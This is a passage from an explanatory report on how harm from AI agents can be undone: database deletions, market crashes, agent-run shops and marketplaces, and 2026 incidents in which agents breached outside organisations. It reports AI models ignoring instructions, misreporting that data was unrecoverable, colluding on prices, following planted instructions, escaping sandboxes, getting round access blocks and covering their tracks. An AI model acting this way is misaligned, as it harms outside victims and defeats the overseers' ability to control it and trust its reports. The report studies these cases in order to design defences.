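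Logs had the best record. They contributed to a full recovery in seven of 25 accounts and never failed completely, because a person could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage by hand. None of the 38 systems offered compensating actions for what an agent had done in the outside world. Several research prototypes do, but Hapuarachchi, who helped to develop RAC, found no public report of anyone using one in real operations.

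### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a coding platform with its own AI agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that it had destroyed every version and that rollback was impossible.

Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. "It turns out Replit was wrong", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. He could have checked the answer against Replit's instructions, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback covers database changes. A rollback also discards everything else done since the chosen checkpoint, so going back to an older one can lose a lot of work.

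The agent had described the deletion correctly but wrongly said it was permanent. This mistake was dangerous because someone who believes their data is gone may start over, or overwrite the storage that still holds it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the claim, reporting that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups.

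Masad promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

### PocketOS's deleted backups

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database in April 2026 did more damage, because it also deleted the backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, removed both in nine seconds. The command deleted the storage volume that held the database and its recent backups, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

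The disruption to PocketOS's customers lasted more than 30 hours. An OECD entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", but that summary is AI-generated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* and The Verge both report that the company eventually recovered the data.

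There is less reliable information about how PocketOS recovered its data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped to restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, and that a full reconstruction would take weeks. If that is right, PocketOS depended on a senior person at another company noticing its problem, which few small businesses can count on.

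When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The agent was right about what it had deleted, since the database and backups had disappeared from PocketOS's account, but the confession did not help recover the data. Its explanation of why it deleted them is less trustworthy, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it describes what led to the action. The Verge advised readers to treat details that came from the chatbot with caution.

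Railway later changed its system to delay deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A delay is a simple way to make an irreversible action reversible. If a provider keeps deleted data for a week and an agent can't shorten that period, people have a week to notice a mistaken deletion before it becomes permanent.

### What makes reversal harder

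Reversal gets harder once other people have relied on what the agent did. For example, an agent might corrupt 50 entries in a car rental company's database at noon without anyone noticing until three o'clock. If the company takes 200 bookings an hour, restoring the noon snapshot would repair the 50 entries but erase 600 genuine bookings. With a good log, the company could repair only the damaged entries, but it would still have to find any customers who had booked a car that the agent had wrongly listed as available, some of whom may already have bought flights.

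Even a well-designed system can affect other people before it reverses an action. Atomix makes reservations before it knows whether the rest of the task will succeed, so a hotel may turn away other guests during a booking that Atomix later cancels. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this trade-off so that Atomix can work with ordinary booking services.

A company can restore a deleted database from one surviving copy, but to fully reverse a leak it has to get every copy deleted. The company that leaked the engineer's passport scan would have to persuade everyone who received it to delete it, and it might not know who they were. If all the recipients use the same service, its administrators can sometimes delete the copies for them. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that if a malicious message spreads from agent to agent, the administrators of the channel could remove it everywhere at once. They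 couldn't remove copies that agents had saved elsewhere.

Finally, an agent can damage the means of reversing its actions, as happened at PocketOS. It may do so by accident, or to cover its tracks, as the Mythos 5 agent did in AISI's tests. In either case, backups, like logs, belong under a separate account where the agent can't change them, and no token it can access should be able to delete them.

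Operators can find out much of this before an incident. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback in advance and identifying irreversible actions so that operators can apply stricter controls to them. A practice restoration would have shown PocketOS that its recent backups were in the wrong place.

### Who can order a reversal

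Operators can order the reversal of anything an agent has done on their own systems, but they shouldn't normally leave that decision to the agent. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether rollback was possible, and an agent that can restore an old snapshot could erase other people's work or the record of its own mistakes. Restoring a snapshot can also bring back a security weakness that the operator has since fixed. It is safer to let an agent discard its own draft or request a rollback, and to name a person who can approve anything larger.

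That person may still need someone else's help. After the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, only Railway could retrieve it. A company can prepare by asking its provider how long deleted data remains recoverable, who can retrieve it, and whether support is available at weekends.

An operator has no such authority over people who dealt with its agent. The hotel decides whether to waive its cancellation fee, unless a contract or law already determines this. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect many businesses to resist reversals, because a shop can't predict how much to stock if customers' agents keep cancelling orders. They think governments might have to require some reversals, as US law already does by letting people dispute fraudulent card payments. An operator also can't simply go into another organisation's computers to repair damage its agent caused, even with good intentions.

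The parties could instead agree on a judge beforehand. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe one arrangement in which two people let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards. This would work best for deals that settle slowly. If the monitor takes a day to decide and the seller ships within an hour, the goods will have left before the decision.

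Easy reversals could also make people careless. A company that can cancel any bad order for free has less reason to supervise its purchasing agent, and might blame the agent whenever it regrets a purchase. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest making reversals part of an insurance policy, with a premium and a deductible. If each cancelled order cost the company $100, it could still cancel a mistaken $40,000 order, but it would have a reason to prevent small mistakes.

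## Delegated economic decisions: market records and simulations

A company that can cheaply undo its agent's mistakes has a reason to delegate more decisions to it, perhaps until nobody on its staff remembers how to make them. This loss of control, which can happen without a criminal or a disobedient agent, is one of the three examples that Bernardi and colleagues use to illustrate adaptation.

In their example, institutions rely more and more on AI because it seems better or cheaper than human decision-makers (the use). Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions alone and on a large scale, and nobody can oversee them (the initial harm). Some of those decisions are much worse than a person's would have been, even if AI decides better on average, and people may lose the ability to decide for themselves (the impact). In the worst case, society permanently loses control.

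Their proposed measures follow the usual three stages:

- **Avoidance:** regulators restrict automation in high-stakes industries and government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines.
- **Defence:** people approve important decisions and auditors check them before anyone acts on them. Other people try to fool the auditors, and the law protects whistleblowers.
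- **Remedy:** government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, as antitrust agencies undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. Institutions share incident reports to find failures too scattered for any one of them to notice.

### Once a firm depends on the system

Suppose a supermarket chain has let an agent order its stock for the past five years. The chain no longer employs its 40 buyers, and its suppliers have rebuilt their systems to deal with the agent.

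Restricting automation would have caused little disruption before the chain's buyers left, but now it would leave nobody to order stock. A trial beforehand might not have helped much, because it would have shown how well the agent ordered stock but not what would happen to the chain after five years without buyers.

A manager who has never bought stock can still approve an agent's orders, but can check only whether this week's order looks like last week's. Bernardi and colleagues expect institutions in this position to start relying on AI auditors, which would add a second system that nobody can check.

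The remedy is the weakest of the three. If a government ordered the chain to switch off its agent, the shelves would be empty within days, so the chain would probably get permission to keep using it.

All three measures require the chain to keep something that it saves money by giving up. The chain could have people place the orders by hand for one week a year, which would preserve some of the skill and show how much had already been lost, but this would raise its costs above those of competitors that didn't. A regulator would probably have to require all chains to do this.

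Nobody has tested these measures on a firm like this. The longest record of software causing economic harm comes from financial markets, where programs were trading in large volumes long before language models existed. In the two best-known cases, the programs followed fixed rules and couldn't write an email or devise a new plan, so the cases are better evidence about speed and safeguards than about how today's agents behave.

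### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of US shares. Mother Jones (2010) identified the firm as Waddell & Reed. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

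Because the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, its own sales could lead it to sell faster. If traders exchanged 40,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 3,600 in the next, and if the volume doubled, it would sell 7,200. Fast automated traders bought many of the program's contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them.

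The S&P 500 was down 4.35% for the day at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% a few minutes later, according to slides from the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator. The rebound began when the futures exchange's Stop Logic function paused trading in E-Mini S&P 500 futures for five seconds.

Many firms' automated systems stopped trading, and some individual shares had almost no buyers left. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes shares trading at a penny or at $100,000. These trades were executed against "stub quotes", placeholder prices from firms that had to quote a price but never expected anyone to accept it.

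*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the official report, gave the large sale a central role in the crash. The CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the sale was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini trading. Both can be right, since a modest sale can do a lot of damage when few people are willing to buy. The seller's instruction had no price limit, which made it a case of faulty delegation, but the crash as a whole was closer to a structural harm.

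US prosecutors also alleged malicious use. In 2015, they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of manipulation, which traders call spoofing. A five-second pause had helped to end the fall almost five years before he was charged.

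### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. In July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function, which couldn't tell when an order had been filled and so kept sending more.

In 45 minutes, Knight's system sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC (2013) reports that Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

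Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made it worse.

The SEC also found that Knight's financial controls couldn't stop orders that took the whole firm over its capital limit. An AI agent with a limit on each purchase likewise needs a limit on its total spending.

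Knight paid a $12 million penalty, far less than it had already lost. It survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million that week. Another trading firm took it over the next year.

### How pauses and cancellations work

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. In the United States today, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two pauses don't apply late in the afternoon. The index hit the first threshold four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Separate rules pause trading in individual companies' shares.

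A trading pause gives people time to find faulty software and buyers time to notice that prices are low. It works only if it covers every place where people can trade. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares while other exchanges carried on, so orders went to exchanges with even fewer buyers. Regulators then introduced pauses that applied to a share on all US exchanges at once.

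A badly chosen threshold can do harm. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading paused.

Exchanges can remedy some losses by cancelling trades. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. If a share cost $40 at 2:40, someone who had sold it at $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it at $17 took the loss because the cut-off was $16.

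The CFTC and SEC found that uncertainty about which trades would stand could make firms less willing to trade in a crisis. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer rules, with a 30% threshold for cancelling trades in events that affect more than 20 stocks. The new threshold would have protected the person who sold at $17. But it did little for Knight in 2012, because most of its trades took place at fairly normal prices. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 stocks affected.

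Cancelling trades also harms some traders. A trader who bought a share at $15 and resold it at $30 could have the purchase cancelled and still have to deliver the share. A fixed threshold at least lets traders know about this risk in advance.

Exchanges can do all this because everyone who trades on them has agreed to their rules. They have a timed record of every trade and can identify the brokers on both sides. They can compare a suspicious price with the price a few minutes earlier and cancel the trade before the shares and money change hands, which in 2010 happened three days later. They don't need to know whether a criminal, a careless programmer or an AI agent caused the trade.

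A marketplace for AI agents could copy these rules if one company ran it and handled the payments. The rules would be harder to apply to an agent that shops across the web, because no single company sees all its purchases or can cancel them, and an item such as a used snowboard may have no normal price.

### Agents that run a shop

In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees and tried to trick it. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let people talk it into discounts. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

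A second phase used newer models and better tools, such as one that showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most helpful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that such contracts have been illegal in the United States since 1958. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It accepted another employee's baseless claim about a vote and then announced that a human colleague was now chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters then took over the testing and found more ways to get free stock. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation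 in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports losses of more than $1,000 across the trials.

These agents had to ask a person before every purchase. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real shops and cafés, and hire staff, "without a single human decision-maker". This is the company's account of its own projects, so it is weak evidence of how well the businesses run.

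### Agents that deal with other agents

In December 2025, Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent to buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted, and the agents negotiated with no further human involvement. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left a participant with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

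Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent using either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, where 4 means fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices.

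The participants were volunteers from one company who had no reason to cheat each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a less friendly market. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. An order counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for, so money spent on a cheap meal without the requested outdoor seating was wasted.

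When given the three best matches, the better models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when there were more search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

This may be partly because every model strongly preferred the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the market, agents took the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. If later models do the same, a business could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices.

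The researchers also had some businesses invent awards and others plant instructions telling agents to avoid their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but planted instructions often got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the business that planted them. These models are no longer the best available, so the exact rates are out of date.

Better models may create a different problem by cooperating against customers. In a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a year and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Customers can't rely on such agreements breaking down, and would have no way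 of knowing that one existed.

### How much people approve

Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist, rather than replace, people making high-stakes purchases. Anthropic likewise says that people shouldn't use agents in the real world the way Project Deal did, with no human sign-off.

Many users stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to monitor the agent instead of approving each step. This can work for code because programmers can often correct it later, but a user who interrupts an agent after a payment has gone through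 still has to recover the money.

The figures don't show how often people approve purchases or how carefully they read each request first. A company can test how carefully people read by occasionally adding obviously wrong orders to the queue and counting how many are approved.

Approval also won't correct agents' preference for the first offer unless the approver can see the alternatives. An agent's request to buy a $260 printer looks reasonable on its own. The manager might refuse it if the screen also showed two offers at $210, or showed that the agent hadn't looked for other offers.

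Using an AI approver doesn't necessarily help. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

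Lawyers have debated whether computers can make contracts since at least the 1990s, as the footnotes of *Governing AI Agents* show, and legislators have partly answered the question. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. Anthropic therefore exaggerates when it writes that legal frameworks for agents that make deals "simply don't exist yet".

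The person who sent the agent is therefore normally bound by what it buys. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 and getting no chance to correct it. It is doubtful whether this covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

Courts sometimes release people from a contract if the other side knew they had made a mistake, but software doesn't know things in the way a person does. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled on a case in which a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had let a trading firm's program sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine had reversed the trades the next day. The court considered what the firm's programmer had known and upheld the contracts because he hadn't expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake. Quoine had no right to cancel the trades because its own terms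 said that completed trades were irreversible. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by including a right to cancel trades in their rules.

Card refunds help with some mistakes. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised purchases to $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer appeared to have the holder's permission. A bank could argue that an agent appeared to have permission if its owner gave it the card number. Courts haven't settled the question.

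| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong printer, within its permissions | The buyer, unless the shop or consumer law allows a return |
| The shop sends nothing, or charges more than the agreed price | The shop, through a card refund |
| A thief's agent uses a stolen credit card | The bank or the shop, except for up to $50 |
| The shop's false description misleads the agent | The shop, if the buyer can prove it |
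| The agent exceeds a limit that the shop could not see | Often the buyer, but this is unsettled |

A signed purchase authorisation would help with the last row, because the shop could see the limit. In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This would protect someone whose agent bought the wrong printer, but not someone whose agent booked a hotel for the wrong week, since bookings for specific dates are an exception. It would not cover the man with two snowboards either, because he bought from a private individual.

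### Harm without an event

Someone who loses $2.45 on a purchase because the seller has a better agent won't sue, and probably won't find out. If this happened to ten million people a hundred times a year, together they would lose $2.45 billion a year, more than five times what Knight lost. These losses wouldn't set off any alarm because no single price would look wrong.

Such losses are hard to detect but can be remedied. Competition authorities already deal with cartels that overcharge millions of people by small amounts. They can compare prices across a market, which no customer can do, and fine the companies responsible. If agents fix prices by email, as the vending agents did, authorities can use the emails as evidence.

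Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower harm that would be much harder to reverse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

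They use the state to explain how this could happen. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has to keep them working and reasonably content. Some governments that live on oil money have less need to do this, and often give their citizens less say. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies could end up in the same position. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and the media, making it harder for voters to change course.

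Kulveit and colleagues think competition could lead people to hand over control to AI systems, even if people have loyal systems of their own to warn them and defend their interests. A company that keeps slow human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both would prefer to keep people in charge. Governments already look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners, but pensioners can vote. The researchers argue that votes may come to matter less when nobody needs the voters for anything else.

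In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and many people's jobs to consist of controlling it, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The first Project Vend experiment supports this forecast, since Claudius lost money and people stepped in. Project Deal is less reassuring, because the people with weaker agents saw nothing that needed correcting. Both experiments were too short and involved too little of the economy to test Kulveit's argument.

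If Kulveit and colleagues are right, most of the measures that worked in financial markets would not apply. A circuit breaker needs a threshold, and nobody knows what share of a country's decisions AI can make before people lose control. Cancelling a trade requires an earlier price to compare it with, and a society that has changed over 20 years has no equivalent baseline. Courts need to identify a victim, a defendant and a harmful act, but each decision to delegate might have been sensible, and most of the people affected might have agreed to it. The harm could also weaken the courts and regulators that would have to remedy it.

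The main remaining option is avoidance, which depends on noticing the trend early. Governments could track how many important decisions people still make, how often human reviewers overrule AI systems, and whether essential services can run for a week without their agents. It would help to decide in advance which results would trigger a restriction, because each year of dependence makes a restriction more disruptive.

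## Case reports: agents that reached other organisations in 2026

In most of the 2026 incidents, an agent that a developer was training or testing got into another organisation's systems without anyone asking it to. Unlike a gradual loss of control, the incidents had dates and obvious victims, although some victims learned the date only months later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case because the victim, the operator and outside investigators have all published accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. On the same day as OpenAI, two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*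 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The trouble began two months before the attack, when some agents that OpenAI was training found ways to leave messages on a shared software service and to get online. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart from each other and off the internet during training.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access |
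| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the messages, and resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
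| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The people who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. They repaired the service as if it had an ordinary security problem, and the tests resumed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

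Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it thought it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, but carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

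An agent that followed another agent's order is hard to classify. No operator, user or attacker had chosen the goal, so it came from the group of agents itself. But an investigator who had only that one agent's log would see an instruction from outside and might conclude that someone had hijacked the agent.

The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI says that its agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

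Hugging Face wasn't the only outside victim. On 9 July, an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for later attacks. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Modal said its own platform was not compromised, and that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

### How Hugging Face responded

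Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with AI. Language models filtered the noise out of its security alerts, and several of the remaining signals together revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, which it says took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Restrictions meant for criminals had hindered a victim, while the attackers turned out to be working with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need one, but it doesn't conclude that hosted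 models should drop their filters.

The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. The attack had happened mostly over a weekend, so the old alerts were probably too slow.

These measures removed the agents from Hugging Face, but the attack was already slowing. Wijk and colleagues explain that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that the break-in had produced little that helped the agents with their tests. It is therefore hard to say how long the agents would have continued if they had found something useful.

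Hugging Face also couldn't stop the agents from going elsewhere. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents targeted OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and it didn't start ending them until eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between their investigations almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

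Hugging Face had a detailed log but seems to have misjudged the purpose of the attack. Its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring system worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but believed the system would reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

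### Which measures failed and which worked

Avoidance failed at OpenAI, which wasn't running its monitors on these tests. The company says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, though OpenAI is the only source for this result. At a rate 100 times lower, about seven agents might have joined the attack instead of 700, or there might have been none, since the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries.

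The agents got in, so defence failed too. Remedy worked best, because Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its credentials without knowing who had attacked it. But neither company could be sure of undoing the publication of private test data, since someone may have copied it.

OpenAI also quarantined the model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. This pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. These pauses gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but they are not adaptation because they act on the models themselves.

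Despite the improvements, an agent in training escaped its restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, which led OpenAI to build Control Room. After the incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

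### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

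OpenAI noticed the breach in August while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for security reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Most of the 84-day delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report:

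- from the breach to its discovery in August: 44 to 74 days
- from the discovery to the email: 10 to 40 days

The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A strict deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but now thinks it is better to warn people before it has all of them.

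OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Few companies that run agents could afford a similar search, although most would also have far less data.

Avoidance could have been as simple as instructing the agent to accept a refusal and stopping its run if it didn't. As a defence, the minister responsible asked for the data on the portal, an old system, to be moved to a better protected one. This is a good example of adaptation because it should help against any intruder, but it doesn't address the files the agent had already seen, which were fairly harmless. The same 84-day delay would matter much more if an agent had taken medical records, because the patients wouldn't have known to watch for fraud during that time.

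### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during security tests that Anthropic believed had no connection to the internet. Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, reported the disclosure at the end of July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic found a fourth case in which a model had accessed outside systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

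The incident should have been easy to avoid, because someone could have discovered the mistake by trying to open a web page from the test machine. Once the package was public, removing it would have protected new users, but each of the 15 systems that had already run it still needed repair. Probably the clearest advantage of prevention in these cases is that one person could have fixed the test, whereas the repairs depended on finding everyone the package had reached.

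One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for 72 days. A false tip is hard to trace to an agent because the agent doesn't have to break into anything to send it, and police forces also receive plenty of false tips from people. The most useful defence is to check a tip before acting on it, which police already need to do. To remedy the harm, Anthropic would have to withdraw the tip and the police would have to find and correct any record based on it, but neither could begin until someone noticed what the model had done.

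### Google, Meta and xAI

Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. In late November, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* also mentioned an unsanctioned attempt by Gemini agents to hack a non-profit organisation, but gave few details. Both cases show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, describes reports that the three developers' incidents involved one testing company. If so, the incidents are weaker evidence that the problem is widespread, because one contractor's mistakes could have contributed to all of them. They would also show a risk of relying on the same contractor, since a developer that has secured its own laboratory can still be exposed through the contractor's.

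Meta had another problem with its AI agent, Muse, outside formal testing. Muse reminded a Meta employee to reply to a private Signal message, which is how the employee found out that it had read the message. They didn't remember giving it access. Reuters reviewed more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by Muse, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Meta called the behaviour isolated and said some of the alarming reports were due to hallucinations, meaning the agent had made things up.

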